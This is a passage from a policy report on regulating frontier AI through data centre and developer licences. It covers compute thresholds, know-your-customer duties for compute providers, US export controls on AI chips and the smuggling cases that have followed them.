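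### Blaming the wrong person, or only the firm

Enforcement can fail by placing the blame on someone too junior to have changed how the company worked, as Forkner's lawyers argued had happened to him in the Boeing case. It can also fail when the company pays and carries on much as before, as prosecutors decided Boeing had done when they found in 2024 that it had broken its agreement.

Statements of responsibilities help with the first problem because the company has to decide who is in charge before anything goes wrong, so it can't choose someone convenient to blame afterwards. If the FAA had required Boeing to name an executive responsible for the accuracy of what it told the agency, investigators could have asked what that person had done to check Forkner's work. They would have needed to prove only that the checks were inadequate, not that the executive had lied. But the duty has to go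 to someone with real power over budgets and deadlines, or the company could appoint a scapegoat.

Personal duties do less to change a company's schedule and incentives, since the company can replace a disgraced manager and keep both. The FAA had more success when it limited how many aircraft Boeing could make, because Boeing then had to improve its factories before it could grow. Similarly, a regulator could stop an AI developer from starting a larger training run until the developer had corrected a failure in its testing.

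Several proposals for AI would give named managers at developers duties like Abarca's. An executive responsible for protecting model weights in a rented data centre would face much the same difficulty. That executive would need evidence that the owner keeps the data centre secure, such as test results and inspection rights, rather than a letter promising it.

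## How a data centre licence would work

A data centre licence would make it illegal to run a large compute facility without a regulator's approval. The operator would have to protect the building, check its biggest customers, keep records of their largest jobs and cut off those customers if the regulator ordered it to. It would not have to judge whether a customer's model was safe.

Most of these duties come from two papers about compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the United States adapt the rules that make banks identify their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives providers four roles: securing their systems, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them and enforcing rules by refusing service.

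Both papers treat the provider as a company, and Heim and colleagues explicitly prioritise the legal entity over the building. Licensing each site separately, as with nuclear plants, would let a regulator suspend one data centre while the operator's others kept running.

### From application to sanction

The simplest trigger for requiring a licence is a site's capacity, the most arithmetic its chips could do in a second. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of this kind at 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ per second, so a site would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. The order required only reports, but a licensing law could use the same measure. Operators know a site's capacity before they switch it on, so they could apply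 for a licence beforehand.

An operator applying for a licence would state who owns the site, how many chips it has, how they are connected and who is responsible for security. Inspectors would visit before the regulator granted the licence. Because data centres often grow in stages, the operator would also need approval to add more than a set number of chips.

Security would be a condition of the licence. Providers usually handle physical security, hardware and the network, while customers control their staff, passwords and data. Heim and colleagues judged that good practice by both groups would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not government-backed hackers. A licence could require more of the operator, but it couldn't stop a developer's employee from giving away a password.

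Operators would check only customers using very large amounts of computing power. In Egan and Heim's design, the operator would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identity of whoever ultimately controls the company, then compare the answers with government registers. It would also ask what the computing power was for. The operator would have to report some customers to the government, such as those with unexplained funding or those wanting far more computing power than the leading models normally need.

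A stricter licence would forbid the operator to start a very large job until the customer proved that it had notified the government. If developers also needed licences, the operator could ask to see the customer's licence. The two schemes would then support each other, and the operator would not have to decide which developers deserve a licence.

For each large customer, the operator would record the type and number of chips, the hours of use and the dates. Heim and colleagues suggest letting regulators see summaries on request and keeping the details confidential unless an investigation requires them. They propose spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. An inspector could also count the chips and compare the operator's records with its electricity bills.

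Operators can already suspend a customer's account, so the power to stop work needs little new technology. But an operator can't normally pick out one model among a customer's jobs without looking at the customer's code or data, so an order aimed at a single model might stop everything the customer does at the site. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $770 million a week. With customers of that size, the regulator would have to make the decision, and the law would have to protect operators that obeyed it from claims for breach of contract.

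Penalties for the operator could start with fines and escalate to a ban on new large customers, a cap on the site's capacity and suspension of the licence. The regulator would have to enforce them. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

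### Building permits and moratoria

Data centres already need permission to use land, connect to the grid and draw water. Officials who grant these permits look at noise, pollution and the strain on local supplies. A company could get all of these permits without knowing anything about its customers, and a site that streams films would need much the same permits as one that trains AI.

A construction moratorium is even blunter than a building permit. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, largely because of the electricity they used. Such a pause limits the growth of computing power but doesn't affect chips already running. To stop a particular training run, an official would need authority over how the site operates, which neither a building permit nor a moratorium provides.

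### Why start with the building

The case for licensing data centres is mostly practical. Frontier AI needs sites so large that outsiders can find them in satellite images, and a company can't hide or move one quickly. These sites cost billions of dollars, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A regulator could therefore identify nearly every important operator before it could reliably test models.

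The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, makes a similar case for international agreements. The board's scientists argue that compute is necessary for frontier AI, detectable, measurable and concentrated in few hands. They also call it "excludable", meaning that others can be kept from using it. A chip, unlike an algorithm, can be in only one place at a time. The chip supply chain is more concentrated than data centre ownership, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

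These properties matter more between rival governments than within one country. A domestic regulator can demand documents and question staff under oath, but a foreign government usually can't. It also would not want to rely on a rival's description of its own models, which requires more trust than counting chips.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one arrangement as promising. A developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would check the notification before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible, but notes that developers could rent data centres in countries outside the agreement.

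Renting out compute also gives a regulator more control than selling chips does. Egan and Heim point out that a government can't recall a chip once it has gone abroad, whereas a provider can limit or end a customer's use at any time.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

The time a training run takes depends on the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and utilisation is 40 per cent. Together they complete 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

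Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year. According to Epoch AI, researchers make such estimates by combining the trend in models' capabilities with data on their training compute, then working out statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software.

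The table shows what would happen to the 29-day run if that rate continued.

| When | Operations for the same capability | Time on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 100,000 |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5 days | 16,700 |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 19 hours | 2,800 |

A year after a model is trained on 100,000 chips, a site with a sixth as many could reproduce it, and a licence threshold of 100,000 chips would miss that site. If the danger came from that fixed level of capability, the regulator would have to lower the threshold every year and license many more sites.

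The real decline may be slower for small sites. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In an invented example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Efficiency gains measured at the frontier could therefore overstate what someone with fewer chips would get.

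Developers also tend to spend efficiency gains on better models instead of making last year's model more cheaply. A fixed threshold might therefore keep covering the most capable new models for some time while missing those that only match older ones. How much this matters depends on whether the older models were dangerous and how well everyone else had prepared for them. Egan and Heim propose regular reviews of the threshold, since better algorithms might justify lowering it and better defences might justify raising it.

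### Anthropic's small training runs

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put some numbers on the threshold problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

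Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is below the threshold in California's law for developers. At the speeds assumed above, a site with 100,000 chips could have trained any one of these models in less than a month.

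*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the online forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because small unmonitored sites might soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also thought the effect on such agreements depended on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Nobody has published that figure, and without it a regulator can't know whether a given threshold is safe.

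Kaplan nevertheless described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements fit together because a developer's final training runs use only a small part of its computing capacity. At 40 per cent utilisation, the roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents that Anthropic used in December 2025 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days, or about 150 such runs in a year. A rule based only on the largest single job would leave out nearly all of this capacity, including what is used for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

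Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. In this model, halving compute while labour stayed the same would slow progress by about 27 per cent. Tadepalli concludes that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this favours rules restricting research compute. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

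Reinforcement learning weakens the case for monitoring pretraining alone. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Caputo warned in January 2025 that laws based on the scale of pretraining would become less effective if progress came from other methods, such as letting a model reason longer before it answers.

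A facility licence is less exposed to this problem than a pretraining threshold, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use chips in data centres. But it would help only if the operator's records covered all of a customer's use, however the customer described it.

### What an operator can see

The table shows what an operator can learn about its customers' work. It draws on Heim and colleagues' analysis, which included interviews with six compute providers.

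| Information | Does the operator have it? | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and payment details | Yes, though a customer can falsify much of it | Who is probably renting the chips |
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The largest job the customer could have run |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work resembles large-scale training |
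| Activity of individual chips and their memory | Some operators collect it | A more precise guess at the type of work |
| Code, training data and model | Usually not, by design | What the customer is building |

The billing records are the hardest to fake. If a customer rents 20,000 chips for 30 days, even perfect utilisation would give it only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The operator can therefore be sure, without inspecting any code, that the customer did not complete a run of 10²⁶ operations there.

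The type of work is harder to determine. From outside the building, training, research and serving users look alike because all three use the same chips and draw a great deal of power. The operator can see more, and Heim and colleagues thought it could probably tell large-scale pretraining from serving the public. Such pretraining typically keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular exchanges between them and little traffic to the internet, while serving the public involves a constant flow of requests from outside.

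Other work falls between training a model and serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers, much as it does when serving users. A research experiment can look like a small training run. When a developer's staff use an unreleased model to write software, this may look like ordinary service to customers, although a regulator would care very much about the difference.

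Researchers have trained software to classify jobs from technical data, with up to 95 per cent accuracy at recognising different types of AI model, but an operator using it could still get mostly false alarms. If an operator ran 10,000 sizeable jobs a year, of which ten needed reporting, a classifier that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would flag about 500 jobs that didn't need reporting, along with nine or ten that did. The tests were also limited, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves on a small range of equipment, and none of their customers was trying to disguise anything.

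Heim and colleagues would combine automatic classification with a declaration from the customer, and follow up when the two disagreed or the classification was uncertain. The operator would then check whether the customer had lied about a specific job, and the regulator could punish the lie even if the job was harmless.

The operator cannot tell from any of this whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or whether the developer skipped a safety test. Where the developer owns the data centre, as SpaceXAI does, there is no outside gatekeeper. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to a firm's internal use, but the regulator would have to do more of the checking itself.

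### Work spread over several sites

A threshold for each site works best if a developer needs one enormous site. However, Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, across several data centres, so a developer can split even a very large training run between sites. A developer might do this for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of electricity in one place.

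Five sites with 20,000 chips each would all fall well below a licensing threshold of 100,000 chips, but together they would equal it. If slower connections between the sites reduced efficiency by a fifth, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 36 days, compared with 29 at a single site. Research would be even easier to divide, because many experiments can run independently.

After banks were required to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers broke large sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime in the United States. An AI regulator could similarly ban splitting a computing job to avoid a threshold, but it would still have to detect the split.

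A regulator could count all the sites under one owner together towards the licensing threshold, so that an operator with five medium-sized data centres would need a licence for each. This doesn't help if a customer rents from several operators, because each sees only its own share of the customer's computing. Egan and Heim suggest that operators share information about such customers, with government guidance on how to do so without breaking competition law. It might be simpler for each operator to report to the regulator, which could add up the figures without telling competitors about one another's customers.

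### Lower thresholds, registers and totals

A lower threshold of 10,000 chips would cover smaller sites, but an unlicensed site just below it could still perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, the amount in the second row of the earlier table, in about 48 days. It would also cover sites that do scientific computing or graphics, so the regulator would receive many more reports about work that posed no danger. One compromise is to require a short registration for medium-sized sites and a full licence for the largest.

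A chip register would track the hardware instead of the building. Owners would record the serial number and location of each advanced chip and report when they sold or moved it. The regulator could then add up a company's holdings across all its sites and ask about missing chips. The register would not show who was renting the chips or why, so the regulator would still need the operators' customer records.

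*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes that each AI company account for all the computing power it uses. The company would record every job in a database with its chip-hours and purpose, such as research or serving customers, and publish the totals. In the paper's illustration, an agreement to slow down would cut research on new capabilities from 66 per cent of a company's compute to 20 per cent. Such reporting has some support in the industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among the figures it publishes, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators examine its internal data.

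Totals are much harder to evade by splitting a job, because every part still counts, but they are easier to misstate. Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that meant 6 per cent of all the compute a company used, the error for a company with Anthropic's capacity in December 2025 would equal about 71,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly six weeks.

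The developer has the main duty in this design because only it knows the purpose of each job. The operator's billing records would provide an independent check on whether the total was complete. This role is narrower than detecting dangerous training runs, but operators can already perform it.

Technical verification might eventually reduce the need to trust either of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors for the connections between chips. These could confirm how much energy the chips used and how they communicated, but not what they were computing. Confidential computing could let a developer and an evaluator run an agreed test on a private model without the developer seeing the test questions or the evaluator seeing the model. Both would get the result. The board warns that this method may not withstand an attack by a government.

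More ambitious devices would be built into the chip and could verify or block particular computations. Expert estimates of what it would take to develop them range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". A regulator drafting a licence now would have to rely on records, declarations and inspections.

### Confidentiality and cost

The records that make a licence useful could also harm the customer, because a competitor could use the size and timing of a training run to work out when to expect a new model. Google, for example, would be an awkward choice to collect extra information about Anthropic, which is both its customer and its competitor. The rules could limit the operator to the data it already needs for billing and maintenance, and have the customer send anything more sensitive straight to the regulator.

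Between governments, the same problem becomes one of national security, because the location and capacity of a data centre may be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres as one option for running sensitive work. Rival governments would build and guard them together, so that each could trust the equipment.

The cost is uncertain. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, which is a discouraging precedent. But banks have to check millions of customers, whereas Egan and Heim expected their rules to affect only a few customers of a few large providers, which already collect most of the necessary data.

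Security would probably cost much more than paperwork if data centres had to withstand attacks by foreign intelligence agencies. Delay could be expensive too. If new AI data centres waited as long for approval as some pathogen laboratories have, billions of dollars of chips would sit idle and lose value. The regulator could avoid much of this delay by reviewing the plans during construction and leaving only the final inspection until the chips were in place.

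## What controls on chips and cloud computing have achieved

No country appears to license data centres for AI safety. China comes closest in form, since companies that sell data centre services there need a telecommunications licence, but getting one doesn't depend on how their customers test AI models.

Britain regulates data centres for security. The government classed them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covers sites that can supply at least 1 megawatt to their computers, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own business. Operators must give the regulator basic information, take proportionate security measures and report serious incidents within 24 hours. They don't need approval to open, so the bill amounts to registration rather than licensing.

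A megawatt can power roughly 700 H100 chips, so these thresholds would cover almost every site that matters for AI. The security duties could make model weights harder to steal, but an operator could meet all of them while a customer trained an untested model.

The existing controls closest to a facility licence are the American export rules administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). These rules restrict who can buy advanced chips and, since November 2026, who can use them remotely.

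| Began | Measure | Main duty | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive order on AI | Report large computing clusters | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Licences for Chinese firms abroad | Get a licence to send them advanced chips in any country | Still in force |
| January 2024 | Proposed cloud rule | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Not final when President Biden left office |
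| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Get a licence to send advanced chips abroad, with exceptions | BIS never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Get a licence for chips that Chinese firms will use remotely in large numbers | In force since 19 November |

### Reporting clusters and cloud customers

Biden's 2023 order required companies to report the location and total capacity of any cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. In September 2024, BIS proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first reports had been due only a year earlier, and the government did not publish them, so outsiders can't judge what the reporting achieved.

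The proposed cloud rule would have gone further. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that American providers would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses and payment details, and identify each account's ultimate owner. If a foreign customer trained a large model, the provider would have had to report the expected computing power, the training dates and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The Commerce Department could have ordered the provider to close an account.

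This resembled the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim had proposed, but it covered only foreign customers. Amazon could have rented Anthropic any number of chips without reporting it. Allison and Triolo also noted that providers would probably have to rely on customers for information about safety testing.

The Commerce Department missed its goal of finishing the rule by the end of 2024. Revoking the 2023 order removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks.

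### Export licences as a substitute

Export controls had a firmer legal basis, and BIS gradually used them to regulate data centres abroad. The controls cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology, so a company may need an American licence to send a Taiwanese-made chip to Malaysia.

In autumn 2024, BIS created a "data center validated end user" status, which let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To qualify, an operator had to describe its security and its customers, and let American officials visit. This is the closest the United States has come to licensing facilities, although the scheme was voluntary and its purpose was to stop chips and computing power from reaching adversaries.

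The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have applied similar ideas worldwide. Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) compares it to wartime rationing, because American cloud companies and certain allies would have had access to far more computing power than other countries. The rule also put some model weights under export control. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

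That announcement caused confusion about Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated in guidance that chips for a company based in China still needed a licence wherever they were going, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig dates the requirement to November 2023. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* said the administration had "left the door open" in the year before the guidance, and that it was unclear how many chips had gone through. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them.

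The administration made it easier to sell some chips to China. From 15 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS would consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 there case by case instead of refusing them by default. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions. The exporter must submit the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers, so a version of the know-your-customer rule survived as a condition of these sales. The exporter must also name any intended remote users from China and several other countries, and the chips' total computing power can't exceed half of what it ships to American customers.

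### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it couldn't lawfully buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

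The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes this gap. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The bureau decides applications case by case.

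The seller of the chips or servers will often be the first to apply for a licence. But if a data centre takes on a customer covered by the rule after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need the licence. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one, or they may lose access to future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see.

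A seller can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. Morgan Lewis explains that "knowledge" in export law includes having reason to know something and being aware that it is highly probable. A customer's refusal to say where its parent company is based would be a warning sign.

The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips, compared with about 100,000 in Biden's 2023 order. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

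At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Smaller runs can still produce good models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. These chips calculate as fast as H100s but have slower connections. A cluster of 750 H800s, just under the threshold, could do the same work in about five months.

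BIS also anticipated that companies might divide work between sites, so the threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work across a network. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company could therefore build data centres in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.

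### Prosecuting smugglers

The November rule is too new to have an enforcement record, but prosecutors have pursued chip smugglers under older rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged in a related case that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company.

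Attorney General Todd Blanche said in December 2026 that the Justice Department had charged 17 defendants over alleged export violations in 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *Blanche Says DOJ Has No Evidence Nvidia or Jensen Huang Broke Laws*). He told ABC that many of them were brokers who had lied and falsified records to get servers into China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*).

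In July 2025, Cadence, an American company, received a $140 million penalty for selling chip-design technology to a Chinese military university, the largest recent penalty that Morgan Lewis discusses. The case did not involve AI chips, but it is relevant because it was the first such settlement to rely on what an exporter had reason to know, including circumstances it was aware were highly probable. The November rule depends on the same standard.

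American law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of an illegal export, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. If a broker could make $3 million by diverting $10 million of chips, the maximum fine of $20 million would deter the broker only if the chance of paying it was above 15 per cent. Many brokers work through shell companies that couldn't pay such a fine, which is Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Prison is a stronger threat if American prosecutors can reach the broker.

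### How many chips reached China

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion, and the whole Hao Global scheme would equal about 4 per cent of that.

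SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has a larger estimate for restricted Nvidia chips in China, more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about a tenth of the combined capacity of the 99 large data centres that Epoch AI covers. If this estimate and the lower one are both roughly right, smuggling grew quickly after 2024, but they measure different things and neither comes from a complete count. A regulator can't calculate what share of smuggling it catches without knowing the total.

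### Megaspeed

The largest known controversy concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia hardware and supplied computing power. Its internal records show $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia equipment subject to export controls on China, including transactions with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026).

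The $13.3 billion covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), and is not an estimate of smuggled goods. Alibaba's Singapore unit paid billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreed to take computing capacity through 2028. Renting chips remotely was generally not an export at the time, so an agreement to supply capacity to Alibaba did not in itself break American law. Selling Alibaba the chips without a licence, even in Singapore, probably would have broken it, as would moving them to China.

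Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from House lawmakers in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026. They asked, among other things, about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Two days later he testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, raised reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

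*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the smuggling occurred after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers. He also said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. The company maintains that it complied with export law. It has developed software to help identify and locate its chips, though Huang acknowledged that not every customer or country would accept it.

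A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Blanche repeated this on 6 December, saying that investigators were looking at Megaspeed and that Nvidia was not a target. But he added that new information could change the department's view (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated'*). Nvidia was still conducting its own investigation and had delayed filing its quarterly results.

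The department's statement is not a finding that Nvidia did nothing wrong. Three people told Reuters that the department had not formally investigated Huang before Trump called him exonerated in November, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026). But the smuggling of Nvidia chips doesn't prove that Nvidia knew about any particular scheme.

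Nvidia is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, but it profits from each sale. Huang also told senators that people who rent Nvidia's chips from other companies are not its customers. The data centre operator that bills those users can identify them much more easily, which is a reason to give it the duty to check them.

### Slower models or safer models

Some early evidence suggests that the controls affect Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The report relied on unnamed sources and described a possible delay, not one that had already occurred.

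DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Some of that business may resume once operators get licences, and Chinese developers may move some of their training to data centres in China.

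Losing access to chips probably makes it harder to develop frontier models. It is much less certain how far the controls have slowed Chinese developers, because smuggling, rented chips and better algorithms have all reduced the controls' effect.

Even a large slowdown would be poor evidence that licensing data centres makes AI safer. BIS considers who owns the customer and where it is based, but not whether the customer has tested its model for dangerous capabilities. It could refuse a careful Chinese developer the same chips that a careless American one can use without a licence. Delaying a Chinese model may count as success for an export control, but under a safety licence a delay is only a drawback unless the developer uses the time to make the model safer.

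A safety regulator could monitor large domestic sites more easily than BIS can track exported chips, because its inspectors could return to the same 100,000-chip site every month, while smugglers can move a few hundred servers through several countries. This advantage would shrink if strict licences led developers to rent computing power abroad.

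## How a developer licence would work

A developer licence would bind the firm that trains a frontier model, wherever it rented its chips. The regulator would decide whether the firm was fit to do this work, then set conditions on its security, its testing and its internal use of models. Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses developers in this way, but both have laws that apply to developers, and several US federal proposals contain parts of a licence.

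### The case for regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should target the firm rather than the model. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, and list possibilities from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as that of a nuclear plant.

One argument for regulating developers rather than models is that rules about models quickly go out of date. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

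Training compute is also hard to define. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and a law would have to specify whether that computing counts. It would also have to specify whether to count a run twice if it fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. If a model above the threshold produces a more efficient design, someone must decide whether the law also covers a smaller model built to that design. States could answer these questions differently, and developers would prefer whatever method of counting kept them below the threshold.

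If a law instead applied to any model that showed a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities, much as strict liability can discourage a company from investigating its own staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers come from the organisation rather than any one model. A developer might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a valuable training method. It might also have a capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has such information. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together, and assessing them separately would miss that danger.

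Finally, they argue that firms change more slowly than models. American law tends to regulate drugs one product at a time, because a drug rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. It supervises banks more at the level of the firm, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. A frontier developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and safeguards after release, and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

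Regulating the firm also avoids having to define what counts as a "new" model. A developer could report every few months on any major new abilities it had found, whether they came from a new model or from changes to an old one.

The point about organisations is the most convincing part of the argument, and it holds whatever triggers the licence requirement. Firms' names and addresses do change slowly, but their budgets change faster.

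### Testing the $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a well-funded newcomer would be covered before its first large training run.

The $1 billion limit already looks low. Anthropic would pass it in about nine days at the rate it was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If spending keeps growing, a fixed limit will cover many firms behind the frontier, which is one of the faults Ball and Ramakrishnan find with compute thresholds. They accept that legislators would have to adjust the spending limit, but expect them to do so less often than with a compute threshold and to find budgets easier to follow than training methods. It is reasonable to expect budgets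 to be easier to follow, because auditors already check how much companies spend.

A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that with so few firms involved, any attempt would be obvious. This reply works for subsidiaries, but less well if five independently owned companies spend $300 million each and share the resulting weights. Together they would spend $1.5 billion, but no common owner would connect them, so the law would also have to count spending on joint projects.

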